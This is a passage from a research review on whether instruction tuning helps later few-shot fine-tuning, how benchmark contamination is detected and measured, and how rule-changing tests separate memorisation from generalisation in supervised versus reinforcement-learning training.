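### A small share of the target's labels

Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, compared a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct with its base model, T5-3B. They tuned Tk-Instruct on 100 examples from each of 757 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, then fine-tuned it on the 119 withheld tasks, both with a separate model for each task and with one model for all 119. They measured performance with ROUGE-L.

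| Labels per target task, at most | T5-3B, separate models | Tk-Instruct, separate models | Tk-Instruct, one joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 65.9 | 66.8 |
| 200 | – | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| 1,000 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| All | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.7 |

The main claim is that the instruction-tuned model matched a fully supervised one with 6% of the target data. The instruction-tuned model scored 70.4 after joint training on all 119 tasks with about 22,000 labels in total. The supervised score of 71.0 came from 119 separate models, so joint training may explain part of the reduction in labels. When both starting models were fine-tuned separately on each task, Tk-Instruct scored 2.8 points higher than the other model with 1,000 labels and about 1 point higher with all the labels.

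That comparison is also unequal, because Tk-Instruct's training inputs included a task definition and two solved examples, while T5-3B got inputs without either. A base model given the same definitions might have closed some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the plain T5-3B on 100 or 200 labels, so they have no base-model score near the few-shot range. Their only comparison model at 200 labels was a T5-3B already trained on the 757 tasks without instructions, which scored 64.3, four points below Tk-Instruct.

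Gupta and colleagues also report that, in joint training, instruction tuning lowered scores by about 23 points on title generation and about 12 on question rewriting. These losses probably come from a labelling error in the table of baseline scores. The printed scores for the joint T5-3B model average 64.0 when weighted by the number of tasks in each category, but the paper gives its overall score as 68.1. If the columns are really in alphabetical order, the average is 68.5 and both large losses disappear. The separate models also show smaller losses, of about 4 points on title generation and 5 on deciding whether a question is answerable, and the labels for those scores appear to be correct.

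### When the base model learned faster

Mueller and colleagues found that instruction tuning made later few-shot fine-tuning harder. They tuned a T5 model with about 770 million parameters on 619 English tasks, then used LoRA to fine-tune both this model and the base model on up to 40 examples from each of 93 tasks in 11 withheld categories. The base model adapted faster and reached higher ROUGE-L scores. It stayed ahead even when the instruction-tuned model had three solved examples in each prompt, as in its earlier training, and the base model had none.

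The proposed explanation is catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining leaves a model's weights in a state from which small changes can produce good solutions to many tasks. Instruction tuning moves the weights towards solutions for its own training tasks, and so possibly away from good starting points for others. On this account, few-shot prompting improves despite the forgetting because the model also learns to recognise from the prompt what it should do.

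If this is right, lighter instruction tuning should do less damage. Mueller and colleagues varied the limit on examples per training task from 10 to 5,000, which raised the total from 6,190 to about 1.5 million. Models trained on fewer examples did better on unseen tasks, both with few-shot fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Wang and colleagues had found that extra examples per task stop helping at about 64, but in this study they made performance worse.

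Training on the smaller sets was also much shorter, with three passes over the data taking fewer than 1,200 steps for the smallest set and almost 300,000 for the largest. But longer training had mixed effects. During one long run, few-shot fine-tuning scores fell sharply over the first 50,000 steps and then began to recover, while few-shot prompting scores rose throughout.

The best support for the forgetting account comes from an experiment in which Mueller and colleagues inserted one training step on C4, the web text used to pretrain T5, after every three steps of instruction tuning. This reduced the damage to few-shot fine-tuning and also improved few-shot prompting, even though C4 contains no instructions or labelled tasks and the model had already trained on it.

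### What the 0.936 correlation means

Mueller and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning and prompting draw on the same underlying knowledge. For each of the 93 unseen tasks, they measured the instruction-tuned model's test loss twice, once after fine-tuning on five examples and once with solved examples in the prompt instead. The two sets of losses had a rank correlation of 0.936, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the tasks.

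A correlation this high could also arise because some tasks are harder than others under any method. A task with long, unpredictable answers will have a high loss however the model learns it. Suppose that each loss is the sum of a task's general difficulty and an independent part specific to the method, with variances V_d and V_m. The ordinary correlation between the methods is then

```
correlation = V_d / (V_d + V_m)
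```

If the variance from task difficulty is 15 times the variance specific to each method, the correlation is 15/16, or about 0.94, even though the methods have only the difficulty of the tasks in common.

The correlations between changes are more informative, because subtracting one loss from another on the same task removes the task's fixed difficulty. When Mueller and colleagues compared models tuned with limits of 50 and 5,000 examples per task, the changes in the two losses had a correlation of 0.705. For changes in ROUGE-L during the long run, the correlation was only 0.245 over the first 50,000 steps and 0.621 over the rest. The two abilities therefore seem to be linked, but not in the early phase, when most of the forgetting happened.

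### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Wei and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 137B | 11B | 3B | 0.77B |
| Examples per task or dataset in instruction tuning | Up to 30,000 | T0's original mixture | 100 | Up to 5,000 |
| Labels per target task | 32, or all | 20 to 70 | 100 to all | 0 to 40 |
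| Fine-tuning method | Ten learned prompt vectors | Rescaling vectors | Further tuning with instructions | LoRA |
| Metric | Accuracy, or F1 | Accuracy among listed answers | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L |
| Fine-tuned base model | Yes, same method | None | Yes, without instructions, 1,000 labels or more | Yes, same method |
| Effect of instruction tuning | +14 points with 32 labels | Not measured | +3 points with 1,000 labels | Negative |

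Only Wei and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned both the base and the instruction-tuned model in the same way on a few dozen labels, so the direct conflict is between those two studies. The fine-tuning method could explain much of the conflict. With learned prompts, LaMDA-PT did worse on some datasets than it had without fine-tuning, whereas LoRA changes how a model processes its input and may have let the base T5 use what it had learned in pretraining.

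Training length is another possible reason. Mueller and colleagues made five passes over the target examples in batches of 32, or at most ten updates for 40 examples, while T-Few used 1,000 updates. Results after ten updates reflect how quickly a model begins to adapt, and the instruction-tuned T5 might have caught up with more updates.

Model size could matter too. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered zero-shot scores on withheld tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is consistent with the forgetting in a much smaller T5. But zero-shot performance improved for T0-3B. None of the four studies fine-tuned both starting models at more than one size, so the effect of size on later fine-tuning is untested here.

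The amount of instruction data can explain only part of the conflict. Gupta and colleagues used 100 examples per task and found a modest benefit, which fits the results of Mueller and colleagues, but FLAN trained on up to 30,000 examples per dataset and had the largest benefit. Differences in scoring don't help explain the conflict either, because choosing among listed answers protects a base model from formatting errors and so should have reduced FLAN's advantage. The target tasks may matter more, since FLAN's were mostly classification, while Mueller and colleagues included tasks such as writing titles and turning data into text.

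### Base and instruction-tuned versions of recent models

Many developers now release base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, so researchers can easily fine-tune both. However, the two versions often differ in more than instruction tuning.

*How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for three such pairs before and after supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step procedures from the web. Any valid procedure without a critical failure gets credit.

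| Model | Base, before → after | Instruction-tuned, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 → 33.1 | 29.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 → 35.2 | 35.3 → 32.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.9 → 26.1 | 30.2 → 22.1 |

After fine-tuning, the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the instruction-tuned model in all three pairs. But the best OLMo model was the instruction-tuned one without further training. *How2Everything* suggests that fine-tuning taught the models to copy one reference answer per goal, although many other answers would have scored well. Such training can do more harm to an instruction-tuned model that already writes good procedures. These results may therefore reflect a poor match between the training data and the score more than a general difficulty in learning.

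The differences were smaller in other comparisons. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model built from Qwen3, describes tests of a small model trained from both starting points.

 

In *Intern-S1*, starting from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model helped only on coding. According to the report, post-training sometimes adds new skills that a later stage can build on, and sometimes only brings out what the base model could already do, in which case the starting point hardly matters. These training runs were much larger than those in few-shot fine-tuning.

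Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions learned faster at first, but their final lead averaged only about 2%. This head start would matter more with very few labels, when training ends early.

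Some recent work supports the idea that strong instruction tuning has a cost. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, weakened it after the fact by scaling down the difference between the two versions:

```
weights(λ) = base + λ · (instruction-tuned − base),   0 ≤ λ ≤ 1
```

Across several model families, values of λ below 1 improved few-shot prompting on classic language tasks but made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Forgetting would explain the few-shot improvement, but so would the tuned models' tendency to give wordy, conversational answers, which İrsoy and colleagues also mention. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports a related problem, that supervised tuning for too long makes a model harder to improve with reinforcement learning, and finds that moving the model's weights back towards the base model restores some of its ability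 to learn.

Another approach is to learn the new task on the base model and transfer the result. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, found that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model directly often brought little improvement or made it worse. They fine-tune the base model instead and add the change in its weights to the instruction-tuned version:

```
new model = instruction-tuned + (fine-tuned base − base)
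```

This is plausible because the two versions have similar weights, which differ by less than 2% on average in Llama 3.1 8B. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues also train a low-rank adapter on the base model and merge it into the instruction-tuned one, but they guide the training with the instruction-tuned model's confidence in each token. With only a few dozen labels, though, much of the base model's training may go toward learning the answer format, which the instruction-tuned model has already learned.

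## Checks on whether the test data were really unseen

A zero-shot score measures performance on an unseen dataset only if the model did not train on that dataset, and researchers can rarely check this fully. They may know the tuning data well, but pretraining data can run to trillions of words, and the developers of commercial models seldom disclose either. If the model did train on the dataset, its zero-shot score is probably too high, and so is the break-even point, the number of labelled examples a fine-tuned model needs to match that score. Pecher and colleagues could not rule this out for some of their general models.

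### Three kinds of leak

The most serious leak occurs when the training data include the test examples and their labels. A model trained on an RTE pair and its label can recall the answer without working out whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Training on the premise alone helps much less.

Labelled examples of the same task, such as RTE's own training set or pairs from MNLI, can also leak into a model's training data. Li and Flanigan (2023) argue in *Task Contamination* that a test is no longer zero-shot once the model has trained on such examples. The model may have learned entailment from them, so its score can still be a fair measure of skill, but the score doesn't show what the model can do without labelled examples.

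Sometimes the tuning data share only label names or a format with the test. A model tuned on lettered multiple-choice questions about history has practised answering with a letter. It will lose fewer points than an untuned model on a chemistry exam in the same format, although the tuning taught it no chemistry.

The effect on the gain from instruction tuning depends on where the leak happened:

```
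measured gain = real gain + (inflation of the tuned score − inflation of the base score)
```

A leak of test data into the pretraining data affects both the base model and the tuned model. If memorised answers add 5 points to each score, the measured gain is still correct. But if only the tuned model can output those answers in a usable form, all 5 points look like a gain from tuning. A leak into the tuning data affects only the tuned model, so it inflates the gain.

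### Searching for copied text

Wei and colleagues checked 26 of FLAN's test sets against its pretraining data. They counted a test example as clean if it shared no run of about 13 words with the pretraining text (the exact length varied by dataset). Then they compared FLAN's score on the clean examples with its score on the whole set.

| Test set | Clean examples | Score on all examples | Score on clean examples |
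|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 61 of 9,536 | 22.4 | 33.0 |
| ANLI, first round (entailment) | 14 of 1,000 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 896 of 1,838 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| RTE (entailment) | 183 of 277 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 1,888 of 2,365 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 983 of 1,165 | 63.1 | 64.2 |

FLAN did not generally do worse on the clean examples, as it should have if copying had inflated its scores. DROP and ANLI overlapped almost completely with the pretraining data, but the overlap was nearly always in the passages, not in the questions or hypotheses. Wei and colleagues flagged only PIQA and ReCoRD, which resemble sentence completion, so a model that had read the full sentence could already have seen the answer.

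Comparing the clean examples with the whole set shows how much the overlap changed the overall score, but it understates the effect on the overlapping examples. On ARC-Easy, the 477 overlapping questions must have averaged about 81.5, or 2.5 points more than the clean ones. Chance could easily produce a difference that large.

The check has a bigger problem on PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande, where its scores are far below the main results. On PIQA, the model scored 23.7 in the check, compared with 80.9 in the main results and 50 for guessing. Wei and colleagues say the check's scores differ slightly from the main results because it used a single prompt for each dataset, but these differences are large. Because the model was mostly failing in the check on these datasets, the results provide little evidence about whether memory helped it when it succeeded.

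A match in a text search proves that the matched words were in the training data, but not that the label was. Finding no match rules out only verbatim copies in the text searched.

### Duplicates in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose training data are public. They used embeddings to search 1% of its pretraining data and all of its later training data, then had another language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test set of competitive programming.

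Standard filters missed almost all of these duplicates. A search for shared 13-word sequences, like the one used for FLAN, removed 6.1% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.1% for MBPP. No single method removed more than 6.5%. Verbatim copies can also get through. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed this error.

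Whether a reworded duplicate counts as a leak is debatable. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, a common programming exercise, and training on common exercises is part of learning to program. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore tested the effect of duplicates by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates had almost no effect.

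Scores on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that the improvement was specific to MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on that test, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a moderate improvement. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The 10 points are therefore an estimate of how much such a leak could raise a score, not of how much Olmo 3's actual MuSR score is inflated.

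Some developers now combine several methods of searching for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items judged similar in meaning. This check covers the tasks added in training, but not the data the starting model was already trained on.

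### Giving a model half the question

When a model's training data are secret, researchers can test what it has memorized. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word. The table gives the percentages for two Qwen2.5 base models and a Llama model of similar size, all from 2024.

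| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luck can't explain a rate of 54.6%, especially since the rate fell to zero on the newest problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama, so it had probably seen the answers as well as the questions. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the newer Qwen3 models.

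Completing the text of a problem proves that the model has seen it, but the model might have been able to solve it anyway, so the test can't measure how much of a MATH-500 score comes from memory. Failing to complete the text is weak evidence that the data were clean, because the model may have read a reworded version.

The same study shows how a pretraining leak can make later training appear to improve a model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning in which a coin toss decided whether an answer earned a reward. Its MATH-500 score rose noticeably, while Llama's didn't. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

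Prompt format explains some of the rise on MATH-500. The base model did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and much of the apparent gain only restored its score without the template. The new problems are unseen, but they also differ from MATH-500 because they all require long calculations. The training used reinforcement learning, so the result only suggests that supervised instruction tuning could bring out memorised answers in the same way.

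Stronger models have memorised test material too. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models were also more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, partly because some tests check for details missing from the problem description.

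### Writing a fresh twin of a benchmark

A more direct way to measure the inflation is to write new problems of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The prompts contained five solved examples from GSM8K's training set, so the results are few-shot.

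The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

Harder new problems could also explain the drops, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may even be slightly easier. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the scores of a model that solves 70% could easily differ by 3 points by chance, so a consistent drop across a family of models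 is better evidence than a drop in one.

A drop in score on new problems shows that the old score overstates how well a model handles them, but not why. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set, which should be higher if the model had trained on it. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a high probability but showed almost no drop. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on its test set, by collecting similar training data or choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the benchmark.

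The absence of a drop doesn't prove that the old test was unseen either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The model could probably solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. Comparing scores on the old test and a new matching test also can't show whether examples of the task leaked into the training data, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems should do equally well on both.

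### Datasets newer than the model

Li and Flanigan looked for leaked task examples by comparing dates. They tested 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 on 16 classification datasets, for a total of 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before developers collected the model's training data, and in 56 it came out afterwards. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label.

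Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both zero-shot and with solved examples in the prompt. Among the 51 pairs with a newer dataset and no other sign of a leak, only one model was significantly better than the baseline.

Newer datasets might be harder than older ones. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of fine-tuned models. This shows that the newer datasets are about as hard as the older ones for models fine-tuned on labelled examples, but they could still be harder zero-shot. They include statements from legal wills and texts on monetary policy, where a model may need labelled examples to learn the annotators' categories.

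The 1 in 51 is also less striking than it sounds, because many of the pairs involve early models such as GPT-J, which had no instruction tuning, and the open models scored close to the baseline even on old datasets. A poor result on a newer dataset therefore doesn't prove that the older ones leaked, although a good result would be fairly strong evidence against a leak. Even then, the dates can mislead. The creators of one dataset tested GPT-3 on it before publication, so OpenAI may have received the examples through its own service.

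Li and Flanigan also searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, for examples of the test tasks. The tuned models' accuracy averaged 10 points higher than LLaMA's in the five cases where they found more than one example, and about 2 points lower in the 18 cases where they found none. This is the most direct evidence in the study that leaked task examples inflate the gain from instruction tuning, but the cases vary widely. Alpaca's largest improvement, 24 points, came on a task with no examples in its tuning data. It also improved by almost 15 points on film-review sentiment with only eight examples, which more likely taught it the answer format than how to judge sentiment.

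They also asked each model to write examples of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 did so for 13 of the 16. They count this as evidence of a leak even if the example matches nothing in the dataset. But a model that knows what entailment is could make up an example, so this is weaker evidence than finding examples in the training data.

### Familiar label names

Named entity recognition means marking the people, places and other named things in a text. In the zero-shot version, the model gets only the names of the types to look for, such as "politician". In *Familiarity*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) studied small models trained for this on synthetic data with up to hundreds of thousands of entity types. Some of the training sets already contained more than 80% of the types used in the tests.

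Golde and colleagues measure how familiar a test label is by comparing it with the labels in the training data. They take the 1,000 most similar label occurrences, rank them, and give the higher ranks more weight:

```
familiarity = Σ (s_k / k) / Σ (1 / k),   k = 1 … 1,000
```

Here s_k is the similarity of the k-th closest occurrence, from 0 to 1. If "politician" itself occurs at least 1,000 times in the training data, its familiarity is 1. If it occurs only 10 times and the next 990 occurrences have a similarity of 0.5, its familiarity is about 0.70.

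One experiment tested whether familiarity, or how close the training types are to the test labels, affects performance by training models on different parts of the same dataset. With NuNER, a model trained on the types closest to the test labels had an F1 of 45.8, compared with 28.0 for one trained on distant types. With PileNER, the scores were 45.8 and 33.3. But a PileNER model trained on a middle group of types did worse than the one trained on distant types, so familiarity doesn't explain all the differences in scores. The groups may also differ in number of examples and annotation quality.

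A high familiarity score shows that the model was trained on similar labels, but not that any test sentences were in its training data. The task may not be new even if the score is low, because the score doesn't cover what the model learned in pretraining. It also doesn't account for how annotators applied the labels, and two datasets can use the same name for different things.

### Giving every model the same practice

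Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the kind of task a test uses. They therefore give every model the same large amount of this training before comparing the models.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using prompts with solved examples. Some dated from before November 2023 and some from after, when developers had begun to describe adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare models trained with the same amount of computation, they fitted

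```
accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r + ε
```

C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the level at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. ε is noise.

The newer models initially led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets for the MMLU comparison, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads fell to about half a point or less, which is not statistically significant. The older models improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

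Memorised test answers would be a poor explanation for the lost lead, since practice on other questions shouldn't erase them. A second experiment supports this. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when each possible answer was scored by its probability. They led by 12 and 11 points respectively when the same questions listed the options to choose from, as MMLU does, so most of that lead must have come from familiarity with the format. On MMLU itself, the lead disappeared when the options were no longer listed.

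If the newer models' lead over older ones disappears after equal practice, it probably came from earlier practice. The newer models may still have had another advantage, since fine-tuning on 600,000 problems could hide a difference in starting ability. A lead that remains could reflect real ability, memorised answers, or too little practice for the older models to catch up.

### How much of the gain is in doubt

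Copied test examples probably explain little of the gain from instruction tuning in FLAN and T0, because the tuning data excluded the tested task types and the untuned models were pretrained on the same text. The audits do not show whether tuning helped the models recall reworded test examples or labelled examples of the task from the web. If it did, the gain in accuracy would still be real, but the results would be less zero-shot.

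We can be less sure that test data were unseen when a model's tuning data are broad or undisclosed. Scores for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna on old classification datasets are weak evidence of performance on unseen tasks, although Li and Flanigan couldn't determine how many points leaked data had added. In zero-shot entity recognition, experiments with NuNER and PileNER suggest that familiar labels can account for 12 to 18 points of an F1 score of about 46.

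For base models from late 2023 onwards, the measured gain from instruction tuning may instead be too small. Many were probably trained on examples in the test's format, like the Index checkpoint trained with instruction data, so their baseline scores already include part of the gain.

MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 can't serve as tests of unseen problems for Qwen2.5, and probably can't for Qwen3 either. The same caution applies to SWE-bench Verified for the frontier models that OpenAI tested. Results on GSM1k suggest that strong models score only slightly lower on new problems of a familiar kind, but those results are from 2024 and cover only school arithmetic. New problems also can't show whether a model depends on a practised procedure. Researchers can test for that by changing the rules of the task.

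## Tests that change the rules of a task after training

A new set of questions written to match an existing benchmark, such as GSM1k, keeps the same rules, so a model can do well on it either by applying a stated rule or by having learned what answers usually look like under that rule. Researchers can tell these apart by stating a different rule in the test prompt. Only a model that applies the stated rule should then change its answers instead of giving the usual ones.

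### A card game with new values

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one face card. The prompt always stated the current rule.

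One of their hands is ace, 3, king, 6, with the ace counting as 1. It has a solution under both rules:

```
training rule (king = 10):   10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24
test rule (king = 13):       (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24
```

A model that still counts the king as 10 will write the first formula, which is now wrong because no card is worth 10. Replacing the 10 with 13 doesn't work either, since 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 is 33. The model has to use the new value and find a new solution.

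Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that checkpoint in two ways, using the same amount of computation for each. One was more supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the same loss as instruction tuning and here taught the model to reproduce expert solutions. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

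In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The table shows the percentage of hands solved, or of individual navigation steps that were correct, under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared starting checkpoint | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
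|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered all four scores and reinforcement learning raised them, which explains the paper's title. On the card task, though, reinforcement learning gained only about 3 points and left 85% of the hands unsolved. The collapse in navigation is probably weak evidence about the model's sense of direction, because a model that answers "northeast" when the only valid turns are left and right gets no credit, even if it has understood the route.

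The card test allowed up to five attempts, with feedback after each. The reinforcement learning model was trained in this format, and its gain depended on it, rising from 0.5 points with one attempt to 6.0 with ten. The supervised data contained only correct first answers, so Chu and colleagues repeated the supervised training with failed attempts and feedback included. The score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that supervised training itself causes the problem, not the data. But the face cards still had only one value in the repeated training.

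Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised training first. Without it, every run failed because the model's answers were too long and unstructured to score. Too much supervised training was harmful, because reinforcement learning couldn't fix a checkpoint that had already overfitted to the old rule.

### Training on more than one rule

In the first reply, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame the restricted training data. They repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They tested Sokoban with new names for the moves, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. They argue that because every training example contained the same statement of the rule, the models could learn to answer without using it.

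To check this, they built a "fake" test in which the prompt stated a new rule but the program scored answers by the training rule. Llama solved 71% of the hands under the training rule, none when the face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake test, so it was still playing by the training rule. Both models did the same on Sokoban. On the cards, however, Qwen solved 23% of the hands under the new rule and 1% in the fake test, so it must have made some use of the new rule.

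Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training. The face cards could all count as 8, all count as 9, or count as 7, 8 and 9, and the prompt always gave their values. Separately, they trained on solutions that included the reasoning before the answer. The table gives the percentage of hands that Llama solved.

| Training | Face cards = 10 | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Some cards numbered 14 to 19 |
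|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Varied rules, answers only | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 |
| One rule, with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 |
| Varied rules, with reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 |

Varying the rule helped a lot when the face cards counted as 5, but hardly at all with the values that Chu and colleagues had used. The difference may be due to large numbers, which were a problem in themselves. As the last column shows, models trained on answers alone also failed when a card showed a number from 14 to 19.

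This is less surprising given how few different hands are possible. Values from 1 to 10 give only 715 sets of four numbers, ignoring order, and the training data contained 10,000 hands, so a model could score well by remembering a formula for most of these sets. If the face cards count as 5, a new hand is still one of the 715 sets, but a hand with an 11, 12 or 13 never is. The original test therefore changed the rule and also required arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers, so the drop to 3.4% may not come from the rule change alone.

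Written reasoning helped most with the unfamiliar numbers, presumably because it taught the models to search for a formula. Varied rules helped more on Sokoban, where they raised Llama's success with renamed moves from zero to 85–91%, while reasoning alone raised it to 21–43%.

These results contradict the conclusion that the data did not cause the problem, because Lin and colleagues changed only the data and kept the ordinary loss. They are weaker evidence that supervised training can replace reinforcement learning, because the written solutions came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also poor in places. On Sokoban with the original move names, Llama reached only 43% after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after supervised training with reasoning. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's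 checkpoint by its average score on the tests, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would in practice.

Wei and colleagues found that using ten templates per dataset helped FLAN little more than using one. This is consistent with the result from varying the card rules, because most of FLAN's templates only reworded the same task. Varying the card rules changed which answer was right, so the model had to use the rules to do well.

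### Training length, data and model size

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether supervised training on mathematics improves a model's performance in other subjects. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions. With eight passes, scores in several other subjects dipped, recovered and ended above the base model's, so stopping after one pass would have wrongly suggested that the training didn't generalise.

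The table compares several kinds of training applied to the same model. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The first three trained models received the same number of weight updates.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
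| 20,000 long solutions, eight passes | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| 2,500 long solutions, eight passes | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 long solutions, one pass | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| The same 20,000 problems with short solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| 20,000 long solutions to a number game | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training with eight passes over 2,500 solutions worked better than one pass over 20,000. If supervised training mainly made a model memorise its examples, this repetition should have made transfer worse. The quality of the solutions mattered even more. Training on the short human-written ones, some of which skip steps, lowered all four scores.

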